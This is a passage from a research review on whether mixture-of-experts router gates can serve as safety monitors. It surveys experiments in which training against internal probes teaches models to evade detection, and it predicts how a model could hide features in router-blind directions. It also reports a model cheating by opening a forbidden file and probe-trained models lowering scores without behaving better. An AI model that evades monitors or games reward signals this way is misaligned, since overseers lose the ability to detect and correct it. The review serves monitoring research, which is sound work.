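Ahrac and colleagues say that the balancing loss "breaks" the match, but "weakens" would be a safer word, because OLMoE still has a match even though its developers used a balancing loss. When Ahrac and colleagues compared responses to the same tokens, the input neurons of OLMoE's selected experts responded more strongly than those of its rejected experts in all 16 layers. The average difference was larger than in Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the loss is harmless.

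They also tested whether OLMoE's experts use the information that the router reads. They kept the selected experts and gate weights fixed and, one layer at a time, removed the component of each expert's input along that expert's router row. Prediction error rose in 15 of the 16 layers, by 1.6 to 54 times as much as when they removed a typical control direction taken from the same expert's weights. This is good evidence of a connection, though the comparison favours the router's direction. An expert usually runs because the token has a large component along that direction, so removing it probably takes away more of the vector than removing a control direction does.

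If a router row mostly summarises its expert's past inputs, a plain average of those inputs should work fairly well in its place. Ahrac and colleagues trained another model whose router compared each token with a running average of the vectors sent to each expert. Its perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router without a balancing loss. Prediction error rose mainly on unusual text, by 0.061 nats for the rarest tenth of tokens and hardly at all for the most common ones. A label based on an expert's average input would probably also be least reliable for rare text.

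## Training experiments: when a monitor is part of the objective

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an MoE model against a gate-based monitor. Watts and Sokol (2026) propose one in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* but have not run it. They would penalise a model for routing tokens to an expert labelled with a particular skill, then check whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere.

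The routing penalties in the previous section don't show what happens when a monitor is part of the objective. Liang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues trained models to match a reference routing, whereas a monitor would penalise routing that looks suspicious. The closest evidence comes from training against detectors that read a model's internal vectors, and it applies to gates only by analogy.

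### Two ways to lower the penalty

Suppose a model gives harmful answers half the time, and a monitor reading its internal values scores harmful answers at 0.8 and harmless ones at 0.2. Training penalizes the average score, which starts at 0.50. It can lower the average to 0.26 by reducing harmful answers to 10% of the total. It can also lower the average to 0.26 without changing any answer, by changing the internal values so that the monitor scores harmful answers at 0.32.

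Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these two effects in the gradient. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and m(y) the monitor's score for it. In simplified form,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[m(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]}_{\text{reward term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla m(y)]}_{\text{direct term}}$$

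The reward term changes how often the model writes each text, while the direct term changes the score a given text receives. If developers use the score only as a reward or penalty, the reward term acts alone. The direct term also acts if they let gradients flow through the monitor into the model.

Gradient descent reduces the total loss, whether or not the resulting behaviour is good. If the task rewards a behaviour that the monitor penalises, the model reaches a lower loss by keeping the behaviour and changing its monitor score than by giving the behaviour up. Pruthi and colleagues' attention models did this when they kept using gender but stopped attending to the words that revealed it. Even without a monitor, safety fine-tuning can change the routing between experts instead of the experts themselves.

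### A fixed detector and a new direction

Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks. In their simplest experiment, an image model had to tell land birds from water birds. All the land birds in the 2,066 training images appeared against land and all the water birds against water, so the model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background.

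Subtracting the model's average vector for birds on land from its average vector for the same birds on water gave a direction representing the background. Training then penalised the model's output for depending on that direction. When the direction was updated regularly, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

When the penalty covered only a fixed direction, the model began to represent the background along a different one. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps accounted for this change and raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85% to 95%.

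A small linear model explains why the background moves. It represents each input as a vector, from which a matrix P removes the unwanted feature's original direction. An output layer with weights w then makes the prediction. Let u be the vector by which the model represents the unwanted feature, and β the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction, which measures how much it helps with the task. Just after the removal, with squared error as the loss, training changes u at the rate

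$$\frac{du}{dt} = \beta\,P w$$

For example, if the feature was in the first of two coordinates, w is (1, 1) and β is 0.5, then Pw is (0, 1). The feature immediately starts to appear in the second coordinate at a rate of 0.5, and more useful features appear faster. The feature appears along a direction that the output layer already uses for other information, so removing it again can also remove some of that information.

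The new encoding is still linear, so a newly fitted linear probe can find it even when the original probe fails. The effect was milder in a language model that Fel and colleagues penalised for relying on sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects. The original detector's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated the examples perfectly.

### Frequent refitting and a nonlinear code

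Frequent refitting gives a new linear encoding little time to develop. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small artificial network by repeatedly finding and removing the linear trace of an unwanted feature. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it.

| Steps between refits | Variance of the feature that a linear probe explains | Accuracy just after a new removal |
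|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 90–93% | about 50% |
| 10 or fewer | at most 1.4% | 80% |

With frequent refits, the linear probe detected almost nothing, but the network was still using the feature. A nonlinear probe explained 99% of the feature's variance.

The network had stored the feature roughly as its product with another feature. Suppose the unwanted feature s and a permitted feature c are each 1 or −1, and a layer stores c and the product sc. The stored pairs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when s is 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when s is −1. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear detector can separate them. A later layer can recover s by multiplying the two numbers in a pair, but this requires a nonlinear step. When the experimenters removed the nonlinear layer above the code, accuracy fell to 50%, although the code still contained the information.

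The image model showed a similar pattern after a method called LEACE removed the linear trace of the background at a middle layer. A new linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59 there, while a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

Each change therefore requires a different detector. A new linear probe finds a feature that has moved to another direction. A nonlinear probe, or a linear probe at a later layer, finds the product code. If all of these probes fail, the feature may be gone, or the layer may store it in a form they can't read. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated codes are possible.

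The evidence for the nonlinear code is narrower than the evidence for the other results. It comes from forcibly removing linear information, a stronger intervention than adding a penalty, in an artificial network that was trained only once per setting. In the language models that Fel and colleagues trained against harmfulness detectors, a nonlinear probe improved on a new linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, and it also did so in models trained without the detector.

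### Rewards and gradients in language models

Fel and colleagues compared the reward and direct terms in a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

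They then subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, either with or without gradients through the probe. Both methods nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model learned to solve the problems honestly 96% to 98% of the time. But the two methods affected the original probe very differently, as the table shows. The table also covers a second experiment, in which they trained two models to stop giving harmful answers. The first row gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions), and the second gives AUC.

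| Behaviour | Original probe before training | After, reward only | After, gradients through a probe | New linear probe after gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

A monitor can thus become nearly useless even when the behaviour improves. Training can also lower a monitor's score without substantially improving the behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to reduce a probe's harmfulness score by sending gradients through the probe. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially only when they updated the probe after every training step.

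Updating the probe during training improved the model's behaviour, but Fel and colleagues found that gradients damaged the original detector whether the training probe was frozen or refitted. Refitting therefore seems to matter most for how the model behaves. Whether the original detector still works seems to depend more on whether training uses gradients or rewards.

A model's internal directions normally change somewhat during training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that ordinary further training rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, but the old probes still worked about as well. In one of Fel and colleagues' reward-only runs, the direction rotated by about 50 degrees and the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84. An auditor should therefore measure how well the probe still detects its target,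 because rotation alone is a poor indicator of whether detection has worsened.

Longer training makes the problem worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUC was 0.30 in one model, so it usually scored harmful answers *below* harmless ones. Fel and colleagues also tried scoring each answer with a frozen copy of the original model, whose internal vectors training cannot change. This greatly reduced harmful answers and mostly preserved the original probe's ability to detect them. But in longer runs the model began to produce moralising passages and repeated refusals, which got low harmfulness scores without being useful.

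Probe-trained models can also avoid harm in odd ways. When asked for bomb-making instructions, Libon and colleagues' model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas. Much of its other output was disrupted text. The score penalizes harm without measuring whether the answer is otherwise good.

Both groups evaluated their probes by running the trained model on existing examples of bad behaviour, which limits what the tests show about monitoring. A model might represent those examples clearly and still produce harmful answers of its own in a form that the probe misses. The few bad answers that remain after training against a probe are likely to be the ones it scored too low.

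### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested two ways of using a probe to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. In preference training, the model wrote five responses to each prompt and learned to prefer the one the probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic internet comments, with the probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss. The probe stayed frozen, and gradients flowed through it.

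The toxicity test used 100 prompts, and the base model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of them. The last three columns of the table show AUCs for the probes used in training, for probes fitted at the start but held out of training, and for probes fitted after training.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
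| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that preference training preserves detectability better. They suggest that the model has to distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which favors keeping the features that the probe used to choose them. This hypothesis is not very convincing, because the training data contains the chosen texts but not the probe's features. Preferences from a text classifier also require the model to distinguish more toxic responses from less toxic ones, yet detection was worst with those preferences.

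A simpler explanation for the difference between the two uses of a probe is whether the gradient passed through the probe. The model could lower the probe's score directly in supervised fine-tuning, but not in preference training, where the probe only sorted texts before training began. This explanation matches Fel and colleagues' results, but it doesn't explain the low scores after training with the text classifier either.

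Those low scores may be partly noise. A toxicity rate of 11% on 100 prompts means 11 toxic responses, and an AUC based on so few examples would be very uncertain. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and warn that their results are noisy. Supervised fine-tuning did little damage, but it also had little benefit, since 35% and 38% differ by only three responses. The study is weak evidence that passing gradients through a probe harms the probe, and no evidence that supervised fine-tuning makes toxicity undetectable.

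A monitor can also start missing toxic responses without its AUC falling. Wehner and Fritz think that supervised fine-tuning lowered all the probe's scores while mostly keeping their order. If a monitor flags anything above 0.5 and every score halves, a toxic response that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.4 and isn't flagged. The AUC doesn't change because the order of the scores doesn't, but the monitor will keep missing the response until somebody lowers the threshold.

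Holding a monitor out of training offers limited protection. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes became slightly less accurate in supervised fine-tuning, although the penalty never used them. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, a penalty at layer 19 damaged the original probes from about layer 6 onwards. A newly fitted detector is a better check, but it needs reliable examples of the bad behaviour. It also shows only that the model represents the behaviour, and a well-behaved model may need that representation to avoid the behaviour.

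### Predictions for gates

The predictions here are inferences, since none of these experiments used a router.

Training should lower a gate-based monitor's score more easily than a residual-stream probe's, because the router has its own weights. Suppose the first coordinate of a token's vector is 1 in harmful answers and 0 elsewhere, and the router's row for the flagged expert is (1, 0, 1). In harmful answers, the coordinate adds 1 to that expert's score. If training changes the row to (0, 0, 1), the score no longer depends on the coordinate, but every expert that runs still receives it. To lower a residual-stream probe's score, training would have to change the vector itself.

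Rerouting hurts performance if the flagged expert does something that other experts can't. For single experts, the loss may often be small, as the removal test by Athmaram and colleagues suggests. Developers could freeze the router's rows during training, but the model could still move information into the part of the token's vector that doesn't affect routing.

The mathematics favours that move. If r is the vector of router scores, the penalty's gradient with respect to the token's vector h is

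$$\nabla_h m = W^{\top}\,\nabla_r m$$

The penalty's gradient is a sum of router rows, so it has no component in the blind part (leaving normalisation aside), whereas the task loss's gradient can have one. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, the penalty would leave nearly 99% of the directions free. By analogy with the linear model, a useful feature should grow in the free directions that later components can read.

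Refitting would then help a gate-based monitor less than it helped Libon and colleagues' probes. A new probe on the full vector can find a feature in any direction, but a new classifier on the gates still receives only what the router passes on. A linear encoding in the part of the vector the router doesn't read would be enough to evade that classifier, so the model wouldn't need a nonlinear one. If the model did this, a new probe on the full vector would detect the behaviour but a new classifier on the gates would not. Reading the router scores at every layer would make this evasion harder.

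If the monitor reads only expert choices, the model could also hide information in the exact gate weights. But such a monitor has an advantage in training, because expert choices have no useful derivative. Developers would probably have to use its score as a reward, and rewards did much less damage to the probes. A monitor that reads the gate weights would have more information, but it would also let gradients flow through it.

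*Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that training can lower the loss by changing what experts compute instead of which ones run. The penalised skill could therefore also move to an unflagged or shared expert. Watts and Sokol expect the skill to degrade instead if developers have confined it to labelled experts from the start of training.

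A monitor could run the model's text through a frozen copy of the original MoE and read the copy's gates, so that training could not change the monitored router. This would require an extra model run for each text, and the model could still learn to write harmful text that the copy routes like harmless text.

Researchers would need to judge the behaviour from the model's outputs, not the monitor's score, to find out which of these happens. They could then restore the original routes, as Liang and colleagues did. If harmful answers became rare during training but returned with the original routes, the improvement depended on routing. If the answers stayed harmful while the monitor's score fell, the model had learned only to choose routes that the monitor scores as harmless.

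### What developers say

Developers' public statements mostly concern the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can still detect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model isn't punished for what it thinks.

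The policy has not always held. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of the training of models it later released. It fixed the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the grading had harmed monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend more broadly that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

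By contrast, Goodfire sets out a plan in *Intentional design* to use interpretability tools to shape training, and promises to develop the approach responsibly. The company therefore has a stake in the mostly favourable results of Fel and colleagues, although their paper also details the damage to their own monitors.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He doesn't know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees no immediate risk or benefit, because the methods would be very hard to fit into the software that now trains those models.

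None of these statements sets a policy for routers, but Watts and Sokol propose that developers should never penalise a model based on a routing monitor's readings. They would still allow penalties based on data or task labels. For example, a developer could train a model to send virology texts to a virology expert, but could not train it to avoid that expert whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

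A monitor can still be under training pressure when it is left out of the loss. Fel and colleagues note that developers apply this pressure indirectly when they adjust rewards or training settings after seeing a model cheat. If developers repeatedly discarded training runs that set off a gate-based monitor, they would select for innocuous routing.

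## Trials of routers designed to be readable

Developers could also design the router to be readable instead of attaching a monitor later. Three recent designs do this. The first routes tokens by their similarity to a reference vector for each expert, the second also shrinks every expert to a single neuron, and the third keeps a running record that only the routers use.

### Semantic anchors

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert i a learned vector aᵢ, its *semantic anchor*. The router scores a token's vector h by its direction relative to the anchor:

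$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{h\cdot a_i}{\|h\|\,\|a_i\|}$$

The number τ is learned and ended up near 9.7. The rest works as in an ordinary router, with a softmax, top-k selection and rescaled gate weights.

The paper argues correctly that an auditor can trace every choice to a measured similarity, but an ordinary router's score is also the product of two known vectors. Nobody chose what an anchor stands for, so to find out what an expert does, an auditor has to look at the tokens it receives, as with an ordinary router. This router also has a blind part. The tokens (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), which got the same scores from the two-expert router in the theory section, would also get the same scores here. With 256 anchors and vectors of 512 numbers, at least half of the directions can't affect how the experts rank.

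Using anchors instead of a linear router made little difference to quality. In matched models with three training runs each, perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with a linear router when training began with one expert per token. When training began with two, the anchors did slightly better (12.52 against 12.57).

The evidence for readability is weaker. Ternovtsii and Bilak traced the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews" through the first layer. The router gave 95% of the weight for "film" to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie", and 74% of the weight for "December" to an expert for months. But it gave 81% of the weight for "positive" to an expert whose top tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and the rest to the expert for months. For three or four of the twelve tokens, the leading expert's top tokens don't obviously explain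 the router's choice.

Three language models then rated the coherence of nearly every expert's typical tokens from 1 to 10, with no information about which router the expert came from. The anchor model's average was 0.12 to 0.18 points higher than the linear model's, a negligible difference. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe matters more for specialisation than the type of router.

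That recipe may limit readability, because it penalises any expert whose average routing probability exceeds 1.02 times an equal share. A common category then has to spread over several experts, and rare categories have to share one, which might be why "positive" ended up with the months. The paper doesn't test whether removing or forcing an expert changes the output in the way its top tokens suggest, and it acknowledges that the computation inside each expert is still opaque.

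### Experts with one neuron

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, by the same two researchers, tries to make the experts readable as well. A matrix P first compresses the token's vector from 1,024 numbers to 64, and the router compares the result with a learned centre cᵢ of length 1 for each of 1,024 experts:

$$r_i = 30\;\frac{Ph}{\|Ph\|}\cdot c_i, \qquad E_i(h) = \text{SiLU}(d_i\cdot h)\,u_i$$

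SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Each expert measures h along one direction, dᵢ, and adds a multiple of one fixed vector, uᵢ. This makes the layer more transparent, because if twelve experts run, their identities and twelve numbers determine its output exactly, whereas an ordinary expert can produce a different vector for every token.

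However, the compression creates a large blind part, as it does in Wong and colleagues' routers. Here the blind part covers at least 960 of the 1,024 directions, and the experts can still respond to those directions through dᵢ. An auditor could therefore see how much each expert contributed but could not tell why from the routing.

To label an expert, the experimenters multiplied uᵢ by the model's output matrix to find the words that the expert directly makes more likely. One expert in the last layer favours "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". The experimenters inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and found a single clear category for about 15%. Another 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into suffixes. A further 12% mostly handled very common tokens and tokeniser artefacts, and the remaining 65% were moderately mixed. The paper nevertheless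 calls the experts "monosemantic by construction", although using a single direction makes an expert's computation simple without guaranteeing that the expert has a single meaning.

This paper does include causal tests. In the knockout test, the experimenters disabled the highest-weighted expert in one layer at a time. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The largest change in the output distribution was a KL divergence of 0.468 nats. These knockouts show that a single expert can affect the output for a given prompt. They are weaker evidence that the experts' labels are accurate, because the experimenters chose the experts by weight and report no comparison with other active experts.

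A second test blocked experts chosen for their labels.

| Label of the blocked expert | Change in probability of words in that category | Change after blocking a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourse words such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

The last two experts rarely ran on the test prompts, so blocking them could hardly have any effect. The random control has the same problem. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run for a token, so a random expert would run only about 1% of the time. A proper control would block another expert that was running.

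Replacing the output vector of the places expert lowered the probability of place names by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. Moving the router's input towards the time expert's centre raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. These tests are decent evidence that some of the labels describe what the experts do. But steering also worked in a model with a linear router, where it raised the probability of place names by up to 293%, so it doesn't depend on the readable geometry.

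### A persistent state for the routers

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* leaves the experts alone and makes part of the router's input traceable. Each token has a state s of 128 numbers, which starts at zero. The routers receive this state but the experts don't. After each layer ℓ, a small learned component adds an update u, and the model limits every number in the state to the range from −5 to 5:

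$$r^{\ell} = W_x^{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + W_s^{\ell}\,s^{\ell}, \qquad s^{\ell+1} = \text{clip}(s^{\ell}+u^{\ell},\,-5,\,5)$$

Let Δs^ℓ be the change that remains after clipping. The state at a later layer L is the sum of all earlier changes, so its contribution to expert a's lead over expert b also splits into a sum:

$$(W_{s,a}^{L}-W_{s,b}^{L})\cdot s^{L} = \sum_{\ell<L}(W_{s,a}^{L}-W_{s,b}^{L})\cdot \Delta s^{\ell}$$

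The paper calls this sum the *routing ledger*. Suppose three earlier layers contribute 1.4, −0.5 and 0.9 to expert a's lead over expert b, a total of 1.8. If the token's ordinary vector contributes −1.0, expert a wins by 0.8. If it contributes −2.5, expert b wins despite expert a's lead in the ledger. The ledger is exact, but it covers only the state's contribution to the decision and does not show what the 128 numbers mean. The updates come from the shared expert.

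The experimenters converted two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, into MoEs with about 1.4 billion parameters. Averaged over three training runs per model, the state changed perplexity by +0.19% and −0.06%, and it added less than 1% to the computation.

To test whether the routers used the state, the experimenters removed its contribution from one router at a time. The selected pair of experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2 model and 69.9% in the Gemma model. Two pairs drawn at random from 16 experts would differ 99.2% of the time, so these routers clearly depended on the state. The experimenters didn't carry the new choices through the later layers, so the test doesn't show whether the answer would have changed. Removing the whole state is also a drastic change. When the state's contribution was halved instead, the pair changed in only about 29% of decisions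 in SmolLM2 and 35% in Gemma.

A separate test did let the rest of the model respond, but it removed only the single layer update with the largest ledger contribution to the decision being studied. Later expert choices changed somewhat, but the output distribution moved by a KL divergence of just 0.0016 nats in the SmolLM2 model and 0.0162 nats in the Gemma model. Removing the entire state and letting the model finish its computation would show how much the output depends on that state.

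The ledger was also an imperfect guide to which updates mattered. In one training run per model, its ranking correlated with the measured effects at 0.37 in SmolLM2 and 0.82 in Gemma. A ranking based on gradients reached 0.77 and 0.89. The ledger's advantage is that an auditor can calculate it directly from the saved updates.

### Which channels remain open

| Question | Semantic anchors | Geometric routing | Persistent state |
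|---|---|---|---|
| Are gate weights rounded or fixed? | No | No | No |
| Is there a residual path around the gate? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are there always-on experts? | None described | None described | Yes, one per layer |
| Are experts small enough to inspect? | No | Yes, one neuron each | No |
| Was readability tested after training pressure? | No | No | No |

Geometric routing reduces how much information one channel can carry by making each expert's possible output simple. The persistent state adds a new channel between routers, but it also records the information that passes through it. In all three designs, the exact gate weights and the residual stream can still carry hidden information.

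Closing the remaining channels would reduce performance, but the effect has been only partly measured. In Chen and Yao's test on already trained models, giving the chosen experts equal weights raised perplexity by up to 50%. The increase would probably be smaller in a model trained with equal weights from the start, since its experts could adapt.

Very small experts seem to lose much of the usual benefit of an MoE. In the semantic-anchor study, a model with 128 experts per layer had 10% lower perplexity than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), the companion paper to geometric routing, a model with one-neuron experts had an average perplexity of 34.22 over three runs, less than 1% lower than the 34.49 of an ordinary model with the same active computation. The setups differ in many ways, and doubling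 the size of each expert made the model slightly worse, so expert size may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

The same paper describes a stricter design in which each expert is a fixed vector. These experts can't respond to the blind part, because the layer's contribution depends only on the expert choices and gate weights. In short training runs, one-neuron experts had 4.4% lower perplexity than the fixed vectors, but those models were far from fully trained and still had the residual path.

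None of the three designs removes that path as well. Doing so would turn the layer into a strict bottleneck. With fixed vectors, equal weights and 12 of 1,024 experts, the layer could pass on at most log₂ C(1024, 12), or about 91 bits per token. Naming a token from the paper's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, which leaves 76 for everything that attention gathers from the context. Such a layer would probably lose accuracy for the same reason hard concepts do when the concept list is incomplete.

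### Why equal quality cuts both ways

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five layouts of the geometric router. One selected 12 experts at once, another selected four experts in each of three rounds and updated the token's vector between rounds, and the other three were variations on these. Over 15 training runs, perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and every pair of layouts passed a statistical test for equivalence within about one perplexity point. An ordinary linear router reached 32.76, but it had 5.3 times as many routing parameters. A similarity router with about as many parameters as the linear router reached 33.14, which is 1.2% higher.

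This suggests that making a router more readable does little harm to the model's quality. But the paper also tested routers that were not trained. Frozen random centres gave a perplexity of 35.03, and a fixed rule that assigned experts by position gave 36.04. A reader could learn nothing about the text's meaning from a log of the position-based choices, yet perplexity was only 6% higher than with the best of the five layouts. Readable routing may do little harm because the model's quality depends so little on which experts run.

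The experts themselves did matter, since removing all of them raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. A finished model can also depend heavily on its own routing, even if training with different routing could have produced an equally good model. For example, random expert choices ruined Chen and Yao's finished Qwen model because its experts had not been trained with random routing.

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, studied this adaptation by training a small transformer together with gates that scaled its attention to each position. Perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with frozen random ones. The difference was much larger when the rest of an already trained model stayed frozen, with perplexities of 37.29 and 46.86. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates shrank from 31.6 points to 6.9 as the number of attention layers that could adapt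 rose from zero to eight. Aquino-Michaels calls this *routing absorption* and suggests it happens because the model has far more parameters than the gate.

If MoE models adapt in the same way, the flexibility that lets them use a readable router with little loss could also make it easier for them to evade a monitor that reads the router. Testing this would require training a readable router against such a monitor, then checking whether the experts' labels still predict what the experts do.
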